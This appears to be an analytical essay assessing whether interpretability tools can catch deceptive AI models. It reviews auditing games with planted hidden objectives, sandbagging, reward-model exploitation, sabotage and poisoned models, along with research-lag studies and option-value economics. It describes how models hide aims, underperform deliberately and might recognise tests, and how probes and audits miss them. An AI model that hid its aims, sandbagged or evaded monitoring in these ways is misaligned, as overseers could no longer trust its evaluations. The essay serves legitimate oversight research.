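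If the insurance claim is right, teams with internal tools should find hidden aims in these games, and they should find more of them than teams that spend the same resources on behavioral methods. The comparison matters more than the number of wins, because a team with internal tools can usually also chat with the model and read its transcripts, so the tools may have contributed nothing to a win.

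A defender can always respond to a loss by saying that planted flaws are unlike real ones. This is a legitimate objection, but it has a price. Let $t$ be the probability that a game is representative of real deception, and let $U$ again be the claim that the research program will work when developers need it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a program that will work wins a representative game 80% of the time, that one that won't work wins 20% of the time, and that either wins an unrepresentative game half the time. A win then multiplies the odds of $U$ by

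$$\frac{P(\text{win}\mid U)}{P(\text{win}\mid \text{not }U)}=\frac{0.8t+0.5(1-t)}{0.2t+0.5(1-t)},$$

and a loss divides them by the same number. That number is 4 if $t=1$, about 1.9 if $t=0.5$, and 1 if $t=0$. So a defender who is certain that the games are unrepresentative can ignore every loss but can't cite any win. Anyone less certain has to count both.

### The hidden objective game

Anthropic researchers ran the best-known auditing game in March 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in its reward model (a second model that scores answers during training) and to keep this aim secret. The biases were odd, such as higher scores for recipes that included chocolate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

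This result is weaker evidence for internal tools than it looks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that auditors using earlier tools such as SAEs had not found the objective without access to the training data. The SAE also had an advantage because its makers had trained it on the documents that planted the flaw. In an ordinary audit, the documents responsible for a flaw would probably be a tiny part of the training set, if they existed at all.

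In July 2025, Anthropic replayed the game with AI agents instead of people, which allowed many attempts from the same starting point. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic says interpretability and training-data search were both key to winning. But it had developed the agent on this game, so the success rates may be too high.

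*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) gives a better idea of what behavioral methods miss. The researchers tried two prompting methods that had exposed the original model's secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. On the new, open model, both rates were close to zero. They then examined a standard SAE not trained on the planted documents and found a feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias. They already knew what to look for, though, and the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. They did not run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

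A natural language autoencoder has since uncovered the original model's objective without the training data. Like the activation verbalizer used on Mythos Preview, it describes activations in words. This result supports the prediction behind the insurance defense that internal tools are getting better, but it comes from one model with one objective, which the whole field has known since 2025.

### Models that hide their abilities

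The UK AI Security Institute ran a game to study sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on tests of its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The other three were harmless, though the red team gave two of them strange habits to provoke false alarms. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell the sandbaggers from the harmless models using transcripts, prompting and probes for deception.

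The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability that each harmless model was a sandbagger above 90%, and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team may have exaggerated its probabilities, but it was still wrong about which models were dangerous.

The probes had been right about Cedar. They gave it high scores on many tests, more consistently than any other model. But the team relied mainly on behavioral evidence because it couldn't establish that the probes were detecting deception rather than something else. It had reason to doubt them, since the strange habits set off the probes in harmless text and the probes did not work on Oak. This is the clearest case in these games of internal evidence against a model that behavioral tests had cleared, and the team would have deployed the model anyway.

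The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct answer to a test question, and Cedar's scores rose so much that the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try this fine-tuning on Oak's weak task, where later analysis found that it would have raised the score by 35 percentage points. The team finished with two correct classifications out of five.

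Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, but it isn't interpretability because it doesn't explain any of the model's computations. Its success weakens the insurance defense, which tends to rest on the assumption that developers will have to understand the model's internals if ordinary tests fail. They may be able to expose the problem by training the model instead. However, this method also produces false alarms, as when one harmless model improved by 10 points on a difficult science test.

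The Institute had only one blue team, so nobody knows how a team without probes would have done. Taylor and colleagues say they can't offer statistical guarantees from one team and ten models, five of which came from a practice game.

Behavioral methods did much better in a game where the flawed models weren't trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five variants of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher who read the most suspicious ones correctly identified all five models within two hours. On its own, the auditor found only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the incriminating ones.

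The auditors in this game did not need tools that examine the model's internals. Comparing it with the sandbagging game suggests, as the insurance defense assumes, that behavioral tests fail because a flaw is concealed rather than because it is serious. However, the two games also had different models, flaws and auditors.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

AuditBench is the most direct test of whether internal tools add information. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviors into copies of an open model, including flattery, a subtle loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behavior in four ways, producing 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

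The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were behavioral and used a second model to write varied prompts for the target. Internal tools did worse, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| Training of the target model | Average effect of adding an internal tool to chat |
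|---|---|
| On documents about the behavior, with weaker training against confessing | +6.7 percentage points |
| On example conversations, with weaker training against confessing | About zero |
| On documents about the behavior, with stronger training against confessing | −3.5 percentage points |
| On example conversations, with stronger training against confessing | −3.8 percentage points |

If the insurance defense is right, internal tools should become more valuable as models get better at keeping secrets. In AuditBench, however, they helped on the easiest models and hurt on the hardest. Behavioral tools didn't help much on the hardest models either, where no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

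An extra tool can make an investigator less effective by distracting it. One steering tool, meant to make the target more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator used its limited effort to pursue them. In other runs, the tool produced good evidence that the investigator didn't understand. An SAE found features for programming-competition formats in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

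A defender can reasonably say that this tests a small investigator as much as the tools. The behavioral tools were no better than chat until the researchers added the second model to write prompts, and internal tools might improve as much with similar help. But the internal tools had already received some help, because the researchers filtered the raw SAE output through several stages to make it readable.

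Even when an internal tool clearly worked, it rarely found something that behavioral tools couldn't. In the easiest version of the model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone exposed the behavior in 1 of 16 runs. Adding an SAE raised this to 8, and adding activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. Two of the behavioral tools reached 15.

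Evidence from other kinds of audit is mixed. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) covers 108 models, each trained on poisoned data that corrupted its behavior on one task. A method that used only the models' output probabilities ranked the corrupted task in the top three of 141 candidates for 66 of the models. Methods based on internal states did so for 29 and 25. The internal-state methods found every corrupted task when the auditor could compare the model with clean versions that had been through similar fine-tuning, but an auditor would seldom have those.

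*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports the opposite result. Steering often revealed substantial bias in models' predictions where a behavioral test found little. A different behavioral test confirmed the bias, so a better behavioral audit could have found it too, although the auditors might not have known to run one without the internal result.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

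Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them through brief training on a narrow subject, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training might be spread much more widely. If so, tests that use planted flaws overstate how well tools that examine a model's internals would find natural ones.

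Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether success on planted flaws carries over to flaws nobody planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected behavior and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

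These experiments gave the researchers a set of claims with known answers, such as "renaming the inputs would change this behavior". They asked a second AI model to predict whether each claim was true, first from the transcript alone and then with one of three interpretability tools. The tools were SAEs, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of them improved the predictions for either of the two target models, whether the predictor came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

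The tools affected individual predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped it. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behavior without connecting them. For true claims, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

This is the best available evidence that games with planted flaws overstate what the tools can do, but it doesn't test deception. The behaviors were visible in the transcript, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden aim doesn't yet know what the behavior is. The researchers also excluded steering, because a predictor that could intervene on the model could more or less run the experiment instead of predicting its result. That exclusion matters because steering was the most useful internal method in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

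Planted flaws may also be harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers often damage a model while planting a flaw in it, and then judge interpretability tools on the damaged model. They examined 19 small models from a published collection using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce if the remaining layers were skipped. The closer a model's general knowledge was to the original model's, the more often the logit lens exposed its planted quirk (a correlation of 0.76).

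Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 models from another collection, keeping the same hidden rules but using a gentler training method. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most of their general ability. But some models in the first collection had the opposite problem, with traces of the training subject that anyone could read from their activations. The bias can therefore go in either direction depending on the training method, so no single discount will correct for it.

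Real deception might also have structure that planted flaws lack. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models may have had no developed concept of what they were doing. A model that worked out for itself that it should fail a test would have to represent the test, its own ability and a reason for hiding that ability, and a probe could look for each of these. But a model with its own reasons to hide might resist attempts to expose it.

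So it would be unreasonable to set $t$ near 0 or 1. The results on natural behavior suggest being more skeptical of wins than of losses, but the evidence of damaged models is a reason not to treat every loss as final, especially for the logit lens.

### Why a clean result proves less than an alarm

Auditors who suspect a hidden aim can confirm it by other means. In one of Anthropic's replays, the agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model it was auditing recommended bottled water too often, then chatted with the model and found that it did. The tool didn't need to be reliable because the agent could check the guess. Auditors can't confirm the absence of an aim this way, so when they find nothing, they must rely on how often their tools detect aims that exist.

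Let $s$ be the chance that a scan flags a deceptive model and $f$ the chance that it flags an honest one. An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by $s/f$, and a clean result multiplies them by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. The developer in the earlier example should release a model if the probability of deception is below about 1%. Suppose the probability is 3% before the scan, and the scan catches 40% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. An alarm then raises the probability to about 20%, while a clean result lowers it only to 1.9%, so the developer should hold the model back in both cases. For a clean result to justify release at the same false-alarm rate, the scan would have to catch at least 69% of deceptive models.

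Researchers can measure $s$, the scan's detection rate, only on planted flaws. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that these are the only cases where anyone knows the true hidden objective. A scan would have to catch nine planted models out of nine before its developers could be 95% confident of a detection rate above 69%. If the initial probability of deception were 50%, the scan would need to catch more than 99% of deceptive models, and establishing that would take over 300 successes in a row. Even then, the figure would apply only to planted flaws like those in the sample.

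Clean behavioral results have the same weakness when models can recognize tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes to predict from a model's activations whether it is in a test or in real use. If the probes do better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests, even if it behaves well in both settings. Showing that this information is present is easier than showing that deception is absent. But a model can have the information without using it, and a probe that does no better than chance may be a bad probe.

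Some researchers have suggested the more ambitious solution of explaining almost all of a model, rebuilding it from the explained parts, and using the reconstruction instead. The reconstruction would leave out any deception in the unexplained remainder. This would work in principle, but existing explanations are far from complete even for small parts of small models. It is also unclear whether explaining 99.9% of a model would be enough, since deception in a very capable model might be in the remaining 0.1% or in combinations of parts that look harmless separately.

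For now, a clean scan should lower a developer's concern modestly, by an amount that depends on measured detection rates, and should rarely settle a release decision by itself. This limits interpretability's value as insurance. Present evidence makes it plausible that interpretability could sometimes expose a deceptive model, but not that it could certify a model as honest.

### A version of the defense that can fail

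Defenders could make the insurance claim testable by committing to a prediction about planted flaws that a thorough behavioral audit has missed. For example, they could predict that by December 31, 2027, auditors with internal tools will find at least 20 percentage points more of these flaws than auditors who spend the same time and money on further behavioral tests, and will wrongly flag no more than 5% of harmless models.

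The score is the share of flaws missed in chat that a group then finds, because those are the flaws the insurance is meant to cover. A tool that only rediscovers flaws already exposed in chat would score zero. Both groups get the same extra resources so that the internal tools can't win just because someone searched longer. The organizers should assign auditors to the groups at random and not tell either group which models are flawed.

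Twenty points is roughly what the best behavioral tools added to chat in AuditBench, so interpretability would have to add about as much as good prompting already does. If the behavioral audit found 58% of flaws, as AuditBench's best tool did, it would miss about 50 of 120 flawed models, leaving those for the two groups to search. A 20-point difference would then mean finding 15 of them rather than 5, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. The limit on false alarms matters because a group could otherwise win by flagging every model, and auditors in the sandbagging game easily came to suspect harmless models.

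The date is the latest compatible with Amodei's 2027 goal of reliably detecting most model problems. It leaves over a year for such a game, and researchers have already published many of the models and tools it would need.

A fair version of the game would include flaws planted by several groups using different methods, along with flaws that arose in ordinary training and were later documented by developers. The organizers would check that the models with planted flaws still worked normally. Given what Karvonen and colleagues found, a tool that helps find planted flaws but not natural ones shouldn't pass. The organizers would also need to keep the flaws secret from the people who build the tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that researchers who optimize too hard for a test task end up fitting its quirks, and gives the example of a lie detector that only notices explicit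 plans to lie.

The defense would fail if the behavioral audit missed hardly any flaws in models trained to hide them, or if it missed many and the internal tools didn't find 20 points more. Based on the AuditBench results, the internal tools seem more likely than not to fall short with today's automated investigators, though Cedar shows that they can pass.

With the hypothetical win rates used earlier and $t=0.5$, failure would nearly halve the odds that the program will work, but it wouldn't prove that interpretability will never work. Defenders who think 20 points is too demanding can propose a different number, as long as they publish it before the game starts.

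## How long does research usually take to change practice?

No published release decision has yet depended on interpretability, and defenders can reply that this is normal for a young field. To check this, we need a base rate for how long other research took to become useful. American government agencies tried to measure this in the 1960s, and medical researchers have done so since.

### Hindsight and TRACES

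In 1965, the US Defense Department began studying whether the research it paid for was improving its weapons. Teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 recent systems, including the Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft, a navigation satellite and a night-vision scope. They looked for science and technology that each system's predecessor had lacked, and traced it back to "events" in which someone had a new idea and tested it. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 events.

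Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that they had classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years from conception to use in weapons, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

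The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, responded with its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Researchers in Chicago traced the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). They found that about 70% of the events in these histories were research with no practical mission, and concluded that all five innovations originated in such research.

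The studies disagree mainly because they looked back over different lengths of time. Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, a period of about 20 years. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and found that undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation. Its history of magnetic ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and shows the most activity in the 1930s, and computer makers first used the materials commercially in the early 1950s. Hindsight's rules would have excluded nearly all of that history.

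The look-back period may not fully explain Hindsight's results. The teams found fewer and fewer events once they went back more than about five years before a system's development. If a lot of useful science lay just before 1945, they should have found more as they approached that date. But older work is also harder to trace, and the teams had about three months per system and relied on people's files and memories. They also deliberately left out any knowledge that a weapon shared with its predecessor, such as Maxwell's equations. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself warned against reading the results as a case against basic science. It doubted that anyone who didn't know wave mechanics could have invented the transistor by looking for a smaller amplifier.

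For interpretability, the difference between the two kinds of lag matters more than the dispute over credit. People who defend interpretability as insurance present it as directed research, since they know which problem they want to solve, so nine years is the closer comparison. That figure is probably too low, because Hindsight's teams could not have observed a lag much longer than 20 years. Someone who defends interpretability as basic science can reasonably ask for 20 or 30 years, but can't also promise that the tools will be ready for a particular generation of models.

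Hindsight also bears on the claim that developers cannot build internal tools quickly once they need them. For the Lance missile, 41% of the events happened after development of the weapon had begun, as did 60% for Minuteman II. The department had started on Lance after receiving assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. Engineers evidently produced much of the knowledge they needed once they had a specific system to build, which weakens the case for preparing far in advance. However, a large share of the knowledge existed beforehand, and missile engineers had years to fill the gaps, whereas AI companies now release new models every few months.

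### Lags in medicine

Medicine has the best-known estimates. In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues examined treatments that very highly cited clinical studies had found effective. The median time from a treatment's first description to its highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half ranged from 14 to 44 years. A longer wait did not indicate a better result. Treatments that later studies contradicted, or found to be weaker than first claimed, had taken a median of 44 years, compared with 17 for those that held up.

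People often quote 17 years as the time that research takes to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed the evidence in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* and found that three groups had arrived at this number by measuring between different points, so their agreement was largely a coincidence. One group might start counting at a discovery and another at a clinical trial.

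These lags probably overstate how long interpretability should take. A new drug has to get through trials and regulators, and then doctors have to change their habits. An interpretability researcher at an AI company can try a new tool on the company's latest model within days. Hindsight's teams found that ideas moved from science to engineering mainly through personal contact, and that research was most useful when the researcher knew the engineers' problems well. Several of the leading interpretability teams work for the companies that train frontier models, so they have a very short path to practice. But they have the disadvantage that models keep changing, whereas human bodies stay much the same while a treatment is being developed.

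### What success stories leave out

Hindsight, TRACES and the 2008 medical study all began with something that worked and traced its origins. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledges this, describing its subject as research whose results people were known to have used. Such studies can estimate how long successful research took, but not how likely research is to succeed.

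Someone deciding whether to keep waiting for a research program to change practice needs to know how often programs succeed, as well as how long the successful ones took. Suppose that 20 of every 100 programs eventually change practice, half of them within 17 years. After 17 years, 90 programs have not changed practice, and 10 of those eventually will. A program that has not changed practice by then has an 11% chance of doing so, down from 20% at the start. Someone who knew only that the median success took 17 years might have estimated 50%.

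Studies that start with promising research and follow it forward avoid this bias. In *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis found 101 articles, published in leading journals from 1979 to 1983, that claimed clear medical promise. About 20 years later, 27 of the discoveries had led to a published randomized trial. Regulators had licensed five for clinical use, and doctors used only one of those widely.

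Interpretability is pursuing many ideas at once, so its overall chance of success can be higher than the 5% rate for single discoveries. If it had 20 independent ideas with a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one worked would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. But the ideas are not independent. Most reverse-engineering methods assume that a network's computations break down into parts that people can understand, and if this is wrong, those methods are likely to fail together. Probes and steering depend much less on this assumption, which may be one reason they reached practice first.

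### Can anyone set a time limit?

Averages over many research programs can't settle when to give up on one of them, and philosophers of science have disagreed about whether anything can. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos proposed judging a program by how its researchers respond to failed predictions. They protect a "hard core" of assumptions and adjust other hypotheses instead. Lakatos called a program progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain failures after they happen.

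Interpretability fits this description fairly well. Its hard core is the assumption that networks contain understandable components. When single neurons did not match single concepts, researchers kept the assumption and added the hypothesis of superposition, which led them to expect that SAEs would recover cleaner concepts. To a considerable extent they did, but the further prediction about SAE-based probes mostly failed, so the record is mixed by Lakatos's standard.

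Lakatos gave no date by which a degenerating program must recover, and one of his examples shows why. In 1815, the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Careful measurements put chlorine at about 35.5, which seemed to refute him, and most chemists dropped the idea. About a century later, physicists discovered isotopes and found that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

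In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), Paul Feyerabend criticized Lakatos's standard for setting no time limit. He argued that such a standard has practical force only with a limit, because a program that looks degenerate today may be about to recover. But any limit could end a program just before its recovery. If scientists may wait, he asked, "why not wait a little longer?" Critics of the option-value defense object to this same freedom to keep waiting.

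In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), Lakatos conceded that scientists can rationally stay with a degenerating program if they admit its poor record and don't hide the risk. But he thought that journal editors should refuse to publish their papers and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. By this standard, interpretability researchers could rationally continue despite a poor record, but they wouldn't be entitled to funding. Foundations would still have to decide when the record had become poor enough to justify refusing it.

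Hindsight's teams found several important contributions from scientists whose peers had disagreed with their approach. Those scientists moved elsewhere and found new funding, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding. A mistaken cut by one funder does less damage if others remain, so a single foundation can set a stricter time limit for interpretability than the field as a whole can.

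In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists should accept the theory with the best overall record of solving problems, but they can reasonably pursue one with a weaker record if it is solving problems faster than its rivals. Nobody has good grounds yet to accept that interpretability can reliably catch deceptive models. Whether to pursue it depends on how fast it is improving compared with behavioral methods, and funders can make that comparison every year instead of setting a fixed deadline.

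The rate of progress is hard to measure, and a few years of it can mislead in either direction. Charbel-Raphaël, one of the field's main critics, was pessimistic about listing the concepts inside a model in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Some of his friends had already tried the idea behind SAEs without success. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he was "genuinely surprised" by how well SAEs worked and that he had been too confident. He suspected that the earlier attempts had lacked computing power. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that outperformed ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. In Laudan's terms, he had become more willing to see people pursue the program but had not accepted its claims.

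A time limit based on his friends' experiments would have come too early, but that does not mean a limit set today would too. People remember Prout's hypothesis and SAEs because they recovered, and those who argue from them are again selecting successes.

### Can anyone plan a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is a mistake to demand a predicted payoff. In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post, he objected that people can hardly imagine beforehand what big breakthroughs will make possible, just as nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Ngo considers interpretability the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thinks this is reason enough to do it. In his view, safety researchers spend too much time reasoning backward from the outcome they want and too little following questions that produce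 useful feedback.

Other safety researchers reply that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. They argue that if such improvements could substantially reduce the risk from AI, researchers should generally prefer them to searching for a new paradigm, which might achieve more or waste years. They add that curiosity-driven work appeals to many scientists, so a field will tend to have too much of it even without encouragement. Ngo partly agrees with this last point. He thought people were probably overweighting interpretability, given how many junior researchers' projects were on it in 2023.

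Electricity is a weak guide to the odds for the same reason that Hindsight's lags are. It is famous because it worked, and few people remember the open-ended inquiries that led nowhere. Ngo's argument shows that a missing application is weak evidence against a young science, but not how many such sciences eventually lead to applications.

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded speculative research, wanted to know whether it could measure the value of basic research. Molander, Milton and Selwyn (1971), in *The Evaluation of Research Supported by a Mission-Oriented Agency*, concluded that nobody can reasonably predict whether a single basic research project will prove useful. But they thought people with deep technical knowledge and a good sense of future problems could probably judge the relevance of a whole subdiscipline. They advised the agency to choose fields by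 their relevance to its mission, and then projects within each field by their scientific quality.

This was the judgment of three analysts who had read the literature and interviewed researchers and managers. They had not tested it, and they listed an experiment on how far ahead experts can predict relevance as possible future work. If they were right, Ngo's objection is a better defense of individual projects than of the field's budget. A funder shouldn't ask a researcher who is tracing one circuit to name the release decision the work will change, but can still ask whether reverse engineering as a whole is likely to matter for safety and whether another field is likely to matter more.

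Molander and colleagues also warned against replacing that judgment with counts. They cited an experiment in which expert panels rated research projects before and after completion. The two sets of ratings agreed with each other but not with numerical indicators, including sophisticated ones based on how later researchers had used the results. A funder could therefore learn little about whether interpretability is succeeding from growth in the number of its papers or citations.

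### When did interpretability's clock start?

We need to choose a starting date to compare interpretability with any of these lags. Amodei dates the work on vision models to 2014–2020 and the first mathematical foundations for studying language models to 2021. In 2023, Anthropic and others showed that SAEs worked on small language models, and in 2024 Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | End of a 9-year lag (directed military research) | End of a 17-year lag (common medical figure) | End of a 24-year lag (median for famous treatments) |
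|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision models, about 2015 | 11 years | 2024 | 2032 | 2039 |
| Language-model circuits, 2021 | 5 years | 2030 | 2038 | 2045 |
| SAEs on small language models, 2023 | 3 years | 2032 | 2040 | 2047 |
| SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | 2 years | 2033 | 2041 | 2048 |

If we start counting from interpretability work on vision models, having no decision-relevant results in 2026 would be slow compared with directed military research. It would be normal by every other comparison in the table.

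Interpretability has had some practical results, though, so the answer also depends on which results count. Anthropic used a monitor built on SAE features to help fix training problems in Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. That was about 11 years after the early vision work, five years after the language-model foundations, and less than three years after the first SAE results on language models. Probes took longer. Alain and Bengio described them in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (2016), and Google DeepMind researchers reported their use in public versions of Gemini about ten years later. For changes to training and safeguards, interpretability has been roughly as fast as Hindsight's directed research, or faster, but it has not yet changed a release decision.

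The right starting date depends on the claim. The general claim that people can reverse-engineer neural networks is as old as the vision work, so its defenders should account for all 11 years. The insurance defense concerns highly capable models, which today are language models, so 2021 is a fairer date for it. The SAE dates are appropriate only for judging SAEs.

Defenders could avoid every deadline by restarting the clock with each new technique. They could count from SAEs after neurons disappointed, and from activation verbalizers after SAEs did. Restarting is sometimes justified, because a new technique can remove the obstacle that stopped the old one. But if defenders judge each technique separately and credit the program with the successes, they also have to count the abandoned techniques as its failures. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, counts them that way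 in his list of disappointing methods.

Calendar years may also exaggerate the field's age, since only a handful of people worked on interpretability in 2015. If the amount of work has doubled every year since 2021, for example, more than half of the work from the first five years would have come in the fifth year and would have had almost no time to affect anything. Hindsight's lags don't have this problem, because its teams measured them from each event rather than from the start of a field. A defender can fairly ask critics to date individual results in the same way, as with the ten years for probes.

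In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. That would be 2030 to 2035, nine to 14 years after the language-model work began, which is an ordinary lag for directed research. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they do, interpretability could develop at a normal speed and still not be ready in time for the first systems it was meant to check.

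## How does the value of waiting fall as years pass without results?

Each year without a decision-relevant result can count against interpretability in two ways. It becomes less likely that the field will ever produce one, and less time remains before the systems it is supposed to check arrive. Economists have methods for valuing options under these conditions, though they developed them mostly for land and factories.

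### What makes an option worth holding

Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed one version of the theory in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple form of it, in which a planner must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land can still develop it next period, after learning more.

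Let $A$ and $B$ be next period's benefits from preserving and developing. A planner who expects to learn these values before choosing can expect $E[\max(A,B)]$. One who ignores the chance to learn would pick whichever choice looks better on average, which gives $\max(E[A],E[B])$. The option value is the difference:

$$E[\max(A,B)]-\max(E[A],E[B]).$$

The value of waiting is never negative, because someone who decides after learning the outcome can do at least as well as someone who committed beforehand. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts left it out by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages.

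In *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, Dixit and Pindyck (1997) apply similar reasoning to companies. A company should require more than an expected profit above zero before investing if future profits are uncertain, it can't recover its costs, and it could invest later. Fisher shows that the two theories have the same mathematical form. In both, postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

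Closing an interpretability research program is harder to reverse than continuing it, because its teams would scatter. Suppose a funder sees a 10% chance that behavioral tests have stopped working on deceptive models, and will learn next year whether they have. If the tests have stopped working, an existing program is worth 30 units after the cost of expanding it. If they still work, continuing the program loses 5. A funder who had to commit now would expect $0.1\times30-0.9\times5=-1.5$ from continuing, and would close the program. A funder who can wait expects $0.1\times30+0.9\times0=3$, because they will close the program next year if the tests still work. They should therefore pay up to 3 units to keep the program going for the year.

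This value disappears if the funder won't learn anything by next year, or if the program is too small to expand in time. It also shrinks if closing the program is easy to reverse. If the funder could rebuild the program when needed for an extra 8 units, closing it now would still have an expected value of $0.1\times(30-8)=2.2$, and keeping it open would add only 0.8. Rebuilding later is a possibility to take seriously, because the missile engineers produced much of their knowledge after development began.

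The cost of holding the option matters too. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) points out that Arrow and Fisher's measure captures the value of learning if one keeps the option open, while Dixit and Pindyck's captures the net value of keeping it open. If the value of learning is 3 units and the program costs 1 unit to run for the year, the net value of holding the option is 2. Anyone who defends the program by citing the value of learning still has to subtract the program's budget.

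### How large a program the theory supports

Option theory is often a reason to spend less now. In *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) found that the ability to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest today, while the ability to back out later raises it. Pindyck calculated that under moderate uncertainty, a company that can't reverse its investments should build much less capacity than one that can. Much of such a company's value comes from its possible future growth.

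A manufacturer can learn about demand by watching the market, but nobody learns whether a reverse-engineering method works without trying it. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* calls this technical uncertainty, meaning that the time and effort a project needs become clear only as the project proceeds. So a funder who wants to know whether the method works has to pay for some research. But the funder can learn from other people's work whether behavioral tests are failing, and can postpone a larger commitment until they fail.

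Together these arguments support a program big enough to test its methods and train people who could lead an expansion, but not a bigger program.

Defenders might reply that developers need to build interpretability in advance because it can't expand quickly. This may be true, but it weakens the option-value argument, because a small program doesn't preserve much of an option if money can't speed up the research later. In Dixit and Pindyck's model, a company that can't expand later has no reason to wait and should invest if the expected benefits exceed the costs, allowing for anything it could recover by withdrawing. A defender of a large program would need to show that it meets this test, with an estimate of how likely the program is to work and how much good it would do.

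How easily people can leave the field also matters. Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a steel company that wants to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed and nobody else wants to buy one. An expert in a single reverse-engineering method might be in a similar position if the method failed. Someone who can train probes and steer models could move to other safety work more easily, so hiring that person is less risky.

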